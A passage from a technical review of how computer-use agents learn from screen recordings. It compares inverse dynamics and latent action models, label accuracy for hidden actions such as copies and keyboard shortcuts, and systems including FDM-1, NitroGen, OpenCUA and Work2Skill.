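If shortcuts make up 5% of actions (s = 5%), accuracy across all actions is 87.1%. In a spreadsheet lesson where one action in five is a shortcut, it is 73.4%. The test score is 91.7% in both cases because the test contains no shortcuts. Some shortcuts are also mislabeled as clicks, which makes the other labels less reliable, and the test misses these errors too. The detector that Lu and colleagues built scored badly on key presses, but this weakness was visible because their test included them.

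The test also differs from a real video because it has equal numbers of each action type. In a real tutorial, many pairs of frames show no action, and some show two. Input logs from people working in desktop software would provide a more realistic test and would include the actions for which the IDM has no label.

### Do better labels make better agents?

The strongest evidence that label quality matters comes from labeling the same videos in two ways. The comparison system, *TongUI* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), turns web tutorials into training data by labeling each step with the action an existing computer-use agent would take. That agent is a version of the open model introduced in *UI-TARS* (2025).

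Song and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models by continuing their training on the new data. UI-TARS-1.5-7B could already operate a computer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the general model that VideoAgentTrek also started from. They tested both fine-tuned models on OSWorld-Verified. They also tested the UI-TARS agent on WindowsAgentArena, a set of tasks on a live Windows desktop.

| Model and test | No extra training | TongUI's labels | Watch and Learn's labels |
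|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |

Training on TongUI's labels made UI-TARS worse and Qwen2.5-VL slightly better. This is probably because Qwen2.5-VL could complete almost no tasks beforehand, so even poor examples helped, while UI-TARS already had skills that poor examples could damage. Adding more video data can therefore harm an agent that already works.

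OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks, so each UI-TARS score has a standard error of a little over two percentage points from chance alone. The 3.8-point gain from Watch and Learn's labels could be partly luck. The 7.3-point gap between the two sets of labels is harder to attribute to chance, and the Windows results are in the same direction.

An earlier version of the paper also tested both labelers on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people carried out on websites. Watch and Learn's IDM was more accurate than TongUI on all five types of action. It got 94.4% of clicks right, compared with TongUI's 72.7%, but only 78.5% of typed text, compared with TongUI's 71.8%.

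The two systems differ in their inputs as well as their accuracy. Watch and Learn's IDM compares the frames before and after an action. TongUI transcribes the tutorial's narration, has a language model turn it into a rough description of each step, and gives UI-TARS one screenshot with that description. UI-TARS was also trained on pairs of consecutive screenshots, some of which showed animations or background updates that no user had caused. That training could help it tell some user actions from background updates, but it can't do so from a single screenshot.

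TongUI is better suited to invisible steps in one respect. If the teacher says "press Control S", the description can include the shortcut, and UI-TARS can label it with its Hotkey action. Zhang and colleagues list HotKey among the common actions in their data. However, TongUI chooses its screenshots from moments when the picture changes noticeably, so a save that doesn't visibly change the screen may never become a step. TongUI also discards steps that UI-TARS labels "wait".

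Filtering is another possible difference. Zhang and colleagues keep only 33% of their original data after removing duplicates, irrelevant tutorials and poor trajectories. Five experienced raters gave the steps an average of 3.22 out of 5 before the last of these filters and 4.12 after it. Song and colleagues describe their comparison as prompting UI-TARS-7B for labels, so it's unclear whether they included this filtering. If they didn't, the comparison makes TongUI look worse than it is.

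The labels for the UI-TARS agent also came from a closely related model. Training a model on its own guesses can reinforce its mistakes, which may explain some of the drop. The labels for Qwen2.5-VL came from a more capable model, which could be another reason they helped.

The labeler with a shortcut label did worse than the one without, but this doesn't show that leaving out shortcuts is harmless. To test that, researchers could label the same videos with two copies of Watch and Learn's IDM, only one of which has a shortcut label and was trained on logged key presses. None of Watch and Learn's labels is a hotkey, so behavior cloning pushes the agent toward other actions in situations where demonstrators used one. Researchers could measure this effect by counting how often UI-TARS uses Hotkey before and after fine-tuning.

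In a second experiment, Song and colleagues put example tutorials into the prompts of three larger models, without changing the models themselves, and varied what the examples contained. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the reasoning in the last row, an explanation for each labeled action.

| Contents of the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
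| Frames | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Frames, actions and reasoning | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

Frames alone didn't help any of the models. Adding the action labels raised the scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points, or about two to six tasks, and adding the explanations raised them by another 1.1 to 1.9 points. Both additions helped all three models, which makes the pattern more believable than any single difference. But the explanations contributed at least as much as the actions, so accurate labels alone don't account for the total gain. With TongUI's labels in the examples, o3 scored 21.1%, slightly below its score with no examples. Examples from randomly chosen tutorials left its score at 21.8%.

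### Learning the actions from the video

Any fixed list of actions will leave something out. A model can instead work out its own list from the video, with no action labels. Latent action models do this by compressing the change between two frames into a code, which is a short list of numbers. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues explain in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) that much of the later work builds on LAPO, a 2023 method.

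1. An IDM takes a frame o and the next frame o′ and outputs a code z.
2. A second network, the forward dynamics model, takes o and z and predicts the next frame. Call its prediction ô′.
3. Both networks train together to make the squared error ‖ô′ − o′‖² as small as possible.
4. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame.
5. A small decoder, trained on a few recordings with known actions, translates the codes into real actions.

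The code has to be much smaller than a frame. Otherwise the IDM could pass the whole next frame through it, and the forward model would only have to copy that frame. With limited room, the code is most useful if it records what changed between frames. If the demonstrator caused most of the changes, the codes come to represent the demonstrator's actions.

The method has worked in games and robotics. LAPA, a 2024 system, used it to train a robot model only on videos of people handling objects. According to Nikulin and colleagues, the model outperformed OpenVLA, which was trained on robot demonstrations with known actions.

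On a desktop, this approach could give "another window comes to the front" its own code. Alt+Tab and a click on the taskbar would probably share that code, since they change the screen in much the same way. Sharing a code would be fine, because the decoder could translate it into either action. An IDM with Watch and Learn's action set has to describe the switch with one of its six labels.

### No code for a copy, a code for a pop-up

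A latent action model still has only the frames to go on, so it can't recover an action that leaves them unchanged. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyze a simplified version in which both networks are linear. With suitable training, the code in that version is

z = D(o′ − o),

where D is a matrix that the model learns. If the clerk presses Ctrl+C and nothing changes, then o′ = o and z = 0. The code is also zero if the clerk does nothing. Strictly speaking, the copy does get a code, but it is the one that means "no change".

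A pop-up notification has the opposite problem. The analysis splits the change between frames into a part q that the demonstrator's action caused and a part ε that came from elsewhere, so that

z = D(q + ε).

The model has no information about which part is which. It keeps whatever reduces the prediction error most, which the paper proves amounts to principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which data vary most. The model therefore keeps the largest and most frequent changes, whoever caused them.

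This can work badly on a desktop. Suppose, for illustration, that a notification covers 400 by 100 pixels, a typed letter covers 10 by 15, and each changed pixel adds the same amount to the squared error. If one notification appears for every hundred letters typed, notifications account for 40,000 units of error and typing for 15,000. A small code would therefore reduce the error more by encoding notifications than by encoding letters. The policy would then learn to predict when a colleague's message will arrive, and the decoder would have to translate that prediction into an action the agent can take.

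In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a linear model: if outside changes affect every part of the observation, no optimal solution keeps them out of the code. They also tested LAPA on pairs of videos in which two different-looking robots make the same movement. They computed a code from the first robot's current frame and the second robot's next frame, then asked the forward model to continue from the first robot's frame. A code containing only the movement would have produced an image of the first robot after moving, but the predicted frame looked like the second robot's. On a standard measure of image similarity, swapping in the second robot's frame lowered the score by 7.3 decibels when the target was the first robot's next frame, but by only 1.9 when it was the second's. The code had included the robot's appearance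 as well as its movement, much as a code computed from a desktop recording could include a pop-up.

Nikulin and colleagues measured how much outside changes hurt an agent in four simulated tasks, where a cheetah, a walker, a hopper or a humanoid has to move. For each task, they collected 5,000 demonstrations with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changes in the body's color. They then compared several ways of using a small number of known actions, at most about 2.5% of the total. They scored each agent relative to one cloned from all the real actions, whose score was set to 1.

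With these distractions, LAPO did worse than ordinary behavior cloning trained only on the few labeled demonstrations. A modified version of LAPO compared frames up to ten steps apart, used codes of 8,192 numbers instead of 128, and no longer had to predict every pixel. Scores on a simple test of how much the codes revealed about the real actions improved eightfold, but the agents' performance only about doubled. The largest improvement came from using the known actions while learning the codes, instead of saving them for the decoder at the end. This agent scored 0.44, the best of the methods compared.

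The result supports collecting some input logs even when the plan is to learn actions from video. On background videos that were new to the models, the codes learned with these labels also predicted actions better than an ordinary IDM did. But the logs can't help the model detect a copy command that doesn't change the screen, because they only help it learn which visible changes to attend to.

Distractions are also harder to tell apart from evidence on a desktop. The background videos in these experiments had nothing to do with the task. A desktop pop-up may be just as irrelevant, such as a meeting reminder, but a "File saved" message may be the only sign that the clerk pressed Ctrl+S. A model that learns to ignore pop-ups would miss it.

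The published experiments come mostly from games, robots and simulated bodies. The closest work on desktop-style software is *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), which uses compressed representations of the screen to score a given list of known actions. Its model predicts the important consequences of each action without drawing the next screen. If clicking "Send" leads to a login page, for example, it's enough to predict that the user will have to log in. This method doesn't discover new actions in unlabeled video. Predicting the next screen also wouldn't be enough for it to choose Ctrl+C over doing nothing, since both lead to the same screen.

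## FDM-1: inferring a copy from the paste that follows

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) can infer the clerk's copy from the paste eight seconds later, but only if its input covers both moments. Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, designed FDM-1 around this idea and announced the model in February 2026.

The company's strongest claim is that an IDM with minutes of video can label the actions in "almost any video" with high confidence. This is convincing for copies that lead to a paste, but less so for several other invisible actions. Even when the label is right, the agent may not be able to learn when to take the action.

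### From 40,000 hours to 11 million

FDM-1 follows the usual three stages. Standard Intelligence trained an IDM on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings with known actions, about 20 times as much as Baker and colleagues had for Minecraft. The company then used the IDM to label 11 million hours of video and trained a policy on part of that video.

Standard Intelligence calls the policy a "forward dynamics model", hence the name FDM. In most other work, including LAPO, that term means a model that predicts the next frame. FDM-1 instead predicts the next action from earlier frames and actions, so it is a policy in the ordinary sense.

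FDM-1's action set sorts horizontal and vertical mouse movements into 49 bins each, with narrower bins for small movements. It has separate entries for scrolling, pressing a key and releasing a key, so it can express any keyboard shortcut. Cmd+C, the Mac version of Ctrl+C, is a press of Cmd, a press of C and two releases. Watch and Learn's IDM had to label a copy as something else, but FDM-1's IDM can label it correctly if it has evidence of the copy.

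Handling minutes of video at 30 frames a second requires heavy compression. Standard Intelligence estimates that a typical model that processes images and text needs a million tokens for one minute of such video, while FDM-1's video encoder fits an hour and 40 minutes into the same number. At those rates, the eight seconds between the clerk's copy and paste take about 1,300 tokens instead of 133,000. Text has to stay legible after compression because the IDM connects the two actions by matching the number in the form with the number the clerk selected in the email. Standard Intelligence tested legibility with a text-transcription task, which its encoder learned about a hundred times faster than a standard encoder did.

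### Filling in the surest actions first

The IDM is a masked diffusion model, which fills in the actions over several rounds.

1. The model receives all the frames of a recording, with masks between them. A mask is a placeholder for an unknown action.
2. For each mask, it calculates how probable each action is, using the frames before and after.
3. It replaces the masks it is most confident about with its predicted actions.
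4. It recalculates the remaining masks, now with the filled-in actions as extra evidence, and repeats until no masks are left. This takes 16 rounds.

In the invoice example, the model would probably fill in the six digits of the approval code early, because each digit appears on the screen as the clerk types it. It might fill in the paste, Cmd+V, next. An earlier Cmd+C then becomes much more likely, and the number selected in the email suggests roughly when the clerk pressed it.

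Filling in labels one after another also prevents some errors in the inferred typing. Suppose a "K" appears on the screen and the key press is equally likely to belong to either of two frames. If the model samples the two labels independently, it produces one K half the time, two a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time. If it fills in one frame first and takes the result into account for the other, it always produces exactly one.

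This may be why an earlier version made so many typos. That version also used later frames, but the company trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, which scores each prediction separately. When a Hacker News commenter asked for figures on this in February 2026, the developer nee1r gave none, but replied that the model has to be generative because a video can have more than one correct set of labels.

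### Which frame gets the copy?

The method may have a weakness with invisible steps, because the later paste shows that a copy happened but not exactly when. Suppose the clerk selects the invoice number and switches windows two seconds, or 60 frames, later. If the copy is equally likely to belong to any of those frames, each has a 1.7% chance of being the copy and a 98.3% chance of being "no action". The most likely label for every frame is then "no action", even though one of the 60 must contain the copy.

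Each time the model fills in "no action" for a frame, fewer frames remain in which the copy could have happened, so the probability of a copy in each remaining frame rises. It is 10% with ten frames left and 100% with one left, so a model that filled in one frame at a time would always end up with a copy.

But 16 rounds are too few to do this one frame at a time. Suppose four frames are left for the last round, each with a 25% chance of being the copy. If the model takes the most likely label for each, it labels all four "no action" and misses the copy. If it samples each label independently, it gets exactly one copy 42% of the time, none 32% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. Longer recordings make this worse. Three minutes of video contain 5,400 frames, so each round has to fill in about 340, and all 60 candidates could fall in the same round.

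This calculation is based on a simplified version of the published description. People tend to copy right after selecting, which makes some frames much more likely than others, and the company may have found a way around the problem. Its announcement gives no error rate for copies or any other action. The exact frame hardly matters to an agent, since a copy anywhere between the selection and the window switch works equally well. An IDM that labeled longer intervals, such as "a copy between second 3 and second 5", would avoid the difficulty.

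### Copies without a paste

Some copies never lead to a paste. Suppose people copy 40% of the text they select, and one in ten of those copies is never used. When no paste follows a selection, the probability that the person copied the text is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.64,

or about 6%. An IDM that keeps the most likely label will write "no action" in all these cases. Out of every 40 copies it finds the 36 that led to a paste, which is a recall of 90%. That would be a huge improvement on VideoAgentTrek's 8% for key presses, and most of the missing copies don't matter, because the demonstrators didn't need them either.

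Copying as a precaution is an exception. Someone who has written a long message in a web form may copy it before clicking Submit, in case the page fails. If the page works, no paste follows. Suppose people always take this precaution and 2% of submissions fail. The labels then include the copy only in that 2% of cases, so a policy cloned from them copies about 2% of the time. In the labels, people also appear to copy their text only when the page is about to fail. The agent can't foresee a failure, so it will usually lose the message when one happens.

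### Clipboard managers, macros and unfamiliar shortcuts

A clipboard manager keeps a list of everything the user has copied, so the clerk can copy the invoice number, then the date, and paste them in either order. If the list appears on the screen, the IDM has better evidence than usual, because the list shows what the clerk copied. But if the clerk presses a shortcut that pastes the item before last, the invoice number appears in the form without the list being shown. An IDM would probably label this Cmd+V, and an agent that followed the labels would paste the date into the invoice-number field. The clerk could also paste an item copied the day before, in which case the recording doesn't include the copy.

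The high frame rate helps distinguish a macro from typing. If a 600-character paragraph appears between two frames a thirtieth of a second apart, it must have come from a paste or a macro. Minutes of history provide some evidence about which, since a paste is less likely if the paragraph hasn't appeared earlier in the recording. But the demonstrator could have copied it before the recording began. Many text expanders replace a short typed code such as ";addr", and if the code is visible for a frame or two, the IDM can label the keystrokes correctly. If the trigger is a single key, like the clerk's F8, the IDM has to guess which key it was.

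Application-specific shortcuts are another problem because their effects are often visible, but the IDM must have learned which key causes them. In the design program Figma, R selects the rectangle tool, while in Photoshop the key is U. An IDM trained on Photoshop but not on Figma might detect that a rectangle tool had become active in Figma and label the key press as U.

A commenter on Hacker News asked about almost this case, a model that had seen a lot of Photoshop but never Figma. The developer nee1r called it "honestly an issue for the inverse dynamics (for app specific shortcuts etc.)", though the team's results for learning interfaces in general were promising. Logged recordings of people using Figma would solve much of this, because the frames show which program is open, but they wouldn't help with shortcuts users define themselves.

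The claim about "almost any video" may therefore hold for most actions in most videos, since people mostly type, click and scroll. It is too strong for videos of specialist software, whose users rely on the shortcuts that the IDM is least likely to have learned.

### Inferred labels compared with contractors' recordings

Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on inferred labels with policies trained on the contractors' recordings. It ran six tests at each checkpoint, with 5,000 attempts per test, on copied virtual machines. Inferred labels gave better results for hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating interface elements. On typing and verbal tests, the policy trained on inferred labels improved more slowly than the one trained on the contractors' data. The company attributes this to noise from the IDM and is considering mixing the two kinds of data.

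The better mouse results don't show that inferred labels are more accurate than real ones, because the two policies learned from different videos, and a larger, more varied collection can make up for some bad labels. The company stopped plotting the contractor results early because that data had begun to repeat.

Label noise is a plausible reason for the slower progress in typing. A click that is a few pixels off usually still hits the button, but one wrong letter makes a word wrong. Some typing can't be read from the screen at all. If a password field shows eight dots, the IDM can count eight key presses but has to guess the characters. But the labeled videos may also contain less typing than the contractors' recordings, which would slow learning even with perfect labels. To test whether label noise is responsible, the company could hold some contractor recordings back from the IDM's training,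 have the IDM label them, and train one policy on those labels and another on the real actions.

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) got similarly mixed results when they used desktop games to prepare a model for controlling robots. They trained one version on 259 hours of gameplay with logged inputs and a second on the same data plus 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay with inferred labels. After further training on robot tasks, the second version succeeded in 83.3% of navigation attempts, compared with 75.3% for the first, but in 92.2% of attempts on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 96.6% for the first. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends more on precise human examples, while navigation depends more on planning.

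Both comparisons are consistent with models learning the general course of a task from inferred labels better than its exact details. That would be a problem for keyboard shortcuts, where pressing a neighboring key can do something completely different.

SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) reports that Standard Intelligence raised $75 million in April 2026 and expects the money to pay for several orders of magnitude more computing power. A larger IDM may well make fewer typing errors, but it still won't be able to read the password, because any eight characters produce the same eight dots.

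### IDMs with shorter windows

In a computer game, a tenth of a second of video after an action is often enough to infer it. Choi and colleagues built Generalist-IDM, an IDM that predicts each key press or mouse event from earlier actions and frames that extend slightly past the current moment. They varied how far ahead the frames extended and measured the results on six games.

| Later video available | Keyboard accuracy | Correlation with real horizontal mouse movement |
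|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 0.11 |
| 50 milliseconds | 49.2% | 0.80 |
| 100 milliseconds | 73.0% | 0.80 |
| 150 milliseconds | 76.7% | 0.89 |
| 200 milliseconds | 74.0% | 0.89 |

In the first row, the model has the same information as a policy, and its predictions of mouse movement are close to useless. Adding 100 milliseconds of later video nearly doubles its keyboard accuracy, and adding more makes little difference. Games respond to most inputs within a few frames, so the evidence appears almost immediately. An extra 200 milliseconds would not help the model infer the clerk's copy, because the paste comes eight seconds later.

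Generalist-IDM labels events in order, so when it reaches a paste, it can't go back and label the copy that came before. FDM-1's IDM can label the paste first and then use it to infer the copy.

The released model was trained on 267 hours of data from 29 PC games, according to open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, and none from office software. Even on unfamiliar games, its keyboard accuracy without extra training was only 48% for Battlefield 6 and 28% for Ogu and the Secret Forest. As with Figma and Photoshop, part of the difficulty may be that the same key does different things in different programs.

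p(doom) built its open IDM for ordinary Mac software, but the model's two-second window is also too short to connect the clerk's copy with the paste. The developers trained it on Mac recordings paired with input logs, and they warn that it can confuse Cmd with Ctrl.

Its F1 score of 0.86 is based on 44 hand-checked clips, each five seconds long. Reviewers sorted 549 key presses, clicks and scrolls by how well the video revealed them.

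| What the video reveals | Actions |
|---|---|
| The effect is visible | 479 |
| The action can be inferred | 21 |
| The type of action is unclear | 25 |
| The action can't be predicted from the video | 24 |

The scoring rules published with the clips count only the first two groups. This is fair for comparing models, since no model could reliably find the other actions. But they leave out 49 of the 549 actions (9%), including the invisible steps. An IDM that found 86% of the counted actions and none of the others would have found 78% of all 549.

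Whether an action is predictable also depends on the length of the clip. A copy that leads to a paste eight seconds later is unpredictable in a five-second clip but could count as inferable in a one-minute clip. A test with longer clips would therefore show whether FDM-1's approach finds copies that p(doom)'s model can't.

### Labels for actions nobody took

An IDM can miss actions, and it can also label actions that never happened. Sampling labels from the IDM's probabilities keeps their proportions right, as in the autosave example, but may put them at the wrong times.

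Suppose clerks save during 30% of the pauses after they fill in a form, and the program gives no sign of saving. An IDM that draws its labels at random at that rate will record a save in about 30 of every 100 pauses, but only about nine of these will match the 30 real saves, so precision and recall are both about 30%.

The trained agent would still save about as often as the clerks did, which is better than never saving, but it may save at the wrong times. If the clerks saved just before risky operations, such as importing hundreds of records, and the IDM hasn't learned that pattern, the agent spreads its saves over all the pauses and starts 70% of the risky imports without saving first.

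Longer windows can make an invented label more believable. Suppose the clerk's F8 macro inserts the supplier's address and the IDM labels this as a paste. In the contractors' recordings, a paste usually follows a copy, so the IDM may also add a Cmd+C earlier, at a point when the clerk had text selected. A person checking the labels would see an ordinary copy and paste.

The effect on the agent depends on what the clerk had selected. If the clerk had selected the same address in the supplier's email, the invented copy and paste are a good way to fill in the field and also work on computers without the macro. If the clerk had selected the invoice number, the agent learns to paste an invoice number into the address field.

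### The agent has to copy before it can paste

Even when the IDM labels the clerk's copy correctly, the agent has to decide whether to copy before there is any paste to see. Let f stand for everything that happens later in the recording. The best policy that behavior cloning can produce is then

π(a | past) = Σ_f p(a | past, f) × P(f | past),

where the sum covers every possible f. The first factor is the IDM's job, and better labels improve it. The second is how likely each future is, given what has happened so far, and no labeling method can make that more certain.

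If people copy 40% of the text they select, as assumed earlier, a policy trained on perfect labels gives copying a probability of 40% when its only information is that some text has been selected. If doing nothing has the other 60% and the agent always takes the most probable action, it never copies. This is the same behavior that VideoAgentTrek's missing labels led to, even though all the labels here are correct.

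More context can remove most of the uncertainty about the action. If the user has asked the agent to enter an invoice, and the form is open with its number field empty, the probability of copying might be 98%, which reduces the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.14. Most recordings don't come with a written instruction, but earlier frames may provide similar context, for example by showing the clerk opening the form before going back to the email.

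A Hacker News commenter made a similar point about FDM-1, arguing that a model with enough past context should be able to work out what someone copied, but that later events reveal a person's decision better than earlier events do.

The past is enough to choose the next action when the earlier frames, earlier actions or instruction contain everything that determined the demonstrator's choice. This is often true of routine work. If the clerk is on the tenth invoice of the morning, the previous nine show the whole procedure, and FDM-1's memory is long enough to hold them. Like VideoAgentTrek's agent, FDM-1 also receives its own earlier actions, so its input shows whether it has already copied a number. The past doesn't have to determine the exact action when several would work, such as pressing Alt+Tab or clicking the taskbar to switch windows.

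Inferring an action from later frames isn't enough when the choice depended on something the policy can't see, such as a code on a phone. Personal taste is a milder example. The LessWrong post *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* proposes testing whether a model can predict which posts on a Twitter timeline a particular person will click. An IDM can easily label the click once the post has opened, but predicting it beforehand requires knowing the person's taste, which the author describes as mostly implicit.

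An agent can also use an IDM to choose its own actions. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes an approach in which one model predicts what should happen next and an IDM infers an action that leads there. This approach can learn from fewer examples than behavior cloning. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (2026) reports that in one task in a 3D video game, behavior cloning needed 66% more demonstrations to reach an 80% success rate. The benefit depends on how accurate the predicted future is.

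The imagined future is still a prediction from the past, so it adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted. Morin and colleagues show that, in a limiting case, this approach and training on an IDM's labels produce the same policy. Predicting only the next frame isn't enough for invisible steps. To produce a Cmd+C this way, the first model would have to predict the filled-in invoice number eight seconds later.

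## Recordings that show or log the demonstrator's input

VideoAgentTrek, Watch and Learn and FDM-1 infer a key press from its effects. Some recordings contain the key press itself, because the demonstrator displayed it on the screen or ran a program that logged it. Copying something is normally invisible in a recording, but if "Ctrl+C" appears in a corner of the video whenever a clerk copies something, those frames differ from the ones in which the clerk did nothing.

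### Reading keystrokes from a video

People who teach software sometimes run a keystroke overlay, a program that displays each key as they press it. In *Help, It Looks Confusing*, Intharah, Turmukhambetov and Brostow (2017) used such overlays in HILC, a system that turns a demonstration into a script for repeating the task.

HILC accepts either an input log or a video with an overlay that shows the input. It finds the overlay and reads it in every frame with text-recognition software. It supports two overlay programs, one for Windows and one for Unix. HILC then sorts the mouse input into left clicks, right clicks, double clicks and drags, with an average accuracy of 95.4%. That figure doesn't measure how accurately it reads the overlay. Only one of the nine example tasks, moving Word files into a folder, used video alone, so HILC provides little evidence that overlays work for shortcuts.

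Access to the user's input doesn't help a system record actions that are missing from its action set. Sikuli Slides, the comparison system in the study, had direct access to input but didn't record key combinations, so nobody could use it to complete a task that required copying an ID and password from a spreadsheet. One participant tried the right-click menu instead, but Sikuli Slides didn't record right-clicks either.

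### NitroGen: 40,000 hours of controller displays

Some video-game players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, collected 71,000 hours of such footage from 818 creators and extracted the players' actions in three stages.

1. A program samples 25 frames from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of controllers to find where the overlay is.
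2. A model takes two consecutive frames of the cropped overlay and outputs which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid.
3. A filter keeps only stretches of video in which the player is pressing or moving something at least half the time. This leaves about 40,000 hours, covering more than 1,000 games.

To train the model in the second stage, the team added controller pictures with random button states to game footage. This gave them 8 million frames with known button states, so nobody had to label frames by hand.

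On recordings of six games with logged inputs, the model predicted button states with 96% accuracy per frame and joystick positions with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). As with rare shortcuts, overall accuracy can hide missed presses if most buttons are unpressed most of the time, so precision and recall for each button would be more informative.

Errors in reading the input overlay are probably less harmful than those of an inverse dynamics model (IDM). An IDM tends to miss the same barely visible actions every time, such as steering a car that is pressed against a wall. The joystick in the overlay moves just as far whether or not the car moves. Reading errors come from things like blurry video and see-through overlays, which have little to do with whether an action had a visible effect.

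A policy trained on the raw frames could learn to predict the pressed button from the overlay, which would be absent during live play. The team therefore covered the overlay before training. A developer using desktop tutorials would also have to cover captions such as "Ctrl+C".

An overlay also doesn't show what a button does. Magne and colleagues note that some players reassign their buttons, so the same press can mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another. User-defined shortcuts would cause the same problem on a desktop.

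The trained policy could still play a range of games. When the team fine-tuned it on 30 hours of a game it hadn't trained on, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch on the same data.

### Are people who display their keys typical?

Controller overlays began mostly among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. Magne and colleagues report that casual players now use them too, and chose videos to cover a range of skill levels. But the 71,000 hours of video come from only 818 people, an average of 87 hours each, so each person's habits strongly affect the dataset.

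People who teach keyboard-heavy desktop software have the most reason to display their keys, and their videos probably contain more shortcuts than ordinary office work does. The extra shortcuts could be an advantage for training an agent directly, since VideoAgentTrek's labels contain too few shortcuts and Watch and Learn's contain none.

These teachers' saving habits would be a disadvantage when training an IDM to label other people's videos, because the IDM would label too many of an ordinary office's saves as Ctrl+S. An IDM trained in one office similarly mislabels saves in another.

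### AgentNet: from key events to actions

With an input log, the demonstrator's actions don't have to be inferred from the picture. If the log contains neither Ctrl+S nor a click on "Save" when a file is saved, the program saved it automatically.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recording program that runs in the background on people's own computers. It saves the screen video, the mouse and keyboard events, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, menus and text fields that many programs provide for screen readers. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps. Some of its logs were used to train VideoAgentTrek's detector.

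AgentNet took six months and cost about $32,000. About $20,000 of that paid for the recordings, and most of the rest paid for written reasoning generated by a language model. The recordings therefore cost roughly five cents per step. At that price, recording as many steps as VideoAgentTrek mined from YouTube (1.52 million) would cost about $72,000, which a large company could easily afford. The economic case for inferring actions is much stronger at FDM-1's scale. Recording 11 million hours at the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid their Minecraft players would cost $220 million.

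Training on recorded actions alone didn't produce a good agent. A model trained only on AgentNet's screenshots and actions completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. The project's largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified after the team added written reasoning, several past screenshots and other training data.

A raw log is too detailed to train on directly. A single Ctrl+C is four events. OpenCUA shortens the log as follows.

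1. It merges consecutive ordinary key presses into a string of text.
2. It turns a combination with a modifier key, such as Ctrl, into one "hotkey" action.
3. It reduces mouse movements to their start and end points and merges scrolls in the same direction.
4. It pairs each action with a frame from just before it. For a click, the frame comes from before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already resting on a button would give the answer away.
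5. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the screenshots before and after each action and marks incorrect or redundant steps, which the training then ignores.

Judging from the rules, some shortcuts could be mistaken for typed text, although Wang and colleagues do not report such errors. In Photoshop, B selects the brush and X swaps the two current colors. The first rule could turn B followed by X into the typed text "bx". If a recording starts while the user is holding Ctrl to press Ctrl+C, the log may contain only the C, which becomes a typed letter.

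The check for redundant steps is a bigger worry, because copying leaves the screenshots before and after it identical. The language model also receives the action, so it may well recognize that Ctrl+C isn't supposed to change the screen. A second Ctrl+S is easier to mistake for a redundant step.

How much harm this does depends on what "ignoring" a step means in practice. Suppose the check wrongly marks most copies as redundant and keeps a fraction r of them. If the software deletes the marked steps from the sequence, the record reads "select, click" in the other cases, and the policy learns to copy with probability r, as with VideoAgentTrek's missed key presses. If the marked steps stay in the history and the training only leaves out their labels, the loss for the moment after "select" is

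L(q) = −r log q,

where q is the policy's probability of copying. This is lowest at q = 1. The policy has fewer examples of copying to learn from, but no examples of skipping it. So when developers are unsure about a step, they do less damage by leaving its label out of the loss than by cutting the step from the record.

The conversion also discards most of the video. *CUA-Suite* (2026) criticizes OpenCUA's sparse screenshots for omitting the visual feedback between actions. For example, a "Copied" message that fades after a second could appear and disappear between two screenshots. *CUA-Suite* instead offers 55 hours of continuous video with detailed action records.

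Finally, a log can contain only the shortcuts that people use. In the project's data, hotkeys make up 1.5% of actions on Windows, 2.5% on macOS and 2.2% on Ubuntu. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task, such as using shortcuts. The paid annotators may therefore use fewer shortcuts than is typical, whereas teachers who display their keys may use more.

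### Work2Skill: instructions from a logged demonstration

*Work2Skill* (2026) uses logs to prompt an agent rather than to train a policy. A language model turns one recorded demonstration into a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent receives in its prompt. The recordings combine screen video, mouse and keyboard events, and accessibility data where the program provides it. The 350 demonstrations last about eight and a half hours in total. Sixty-four show tasks from MyPCBench, a test of personal and office work, and 286 show tasks from OSWorld-Verified.

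The team tested four models with and without the skills. The skills raised average scores by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on the OSWorld-Verified tasks. In these tests the agent attempted the same task that a person had demonstrated, which is an easy case. The skills also raised scores by 3.9 to 8.6 points on altered versions of the MyPCBench tasks, such as booking a flight to a different city on a different day.

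The team tested which evidence mattered by removing parts of it and having GPT-5.5 write and use new skills for the 64 MyPCBench tasks. The agent fully completed 31 tasks with all the evidence but only 17 without the key logs, close to the 15 it completed with no skill. No other removal reduced the number of completed tasks as much.

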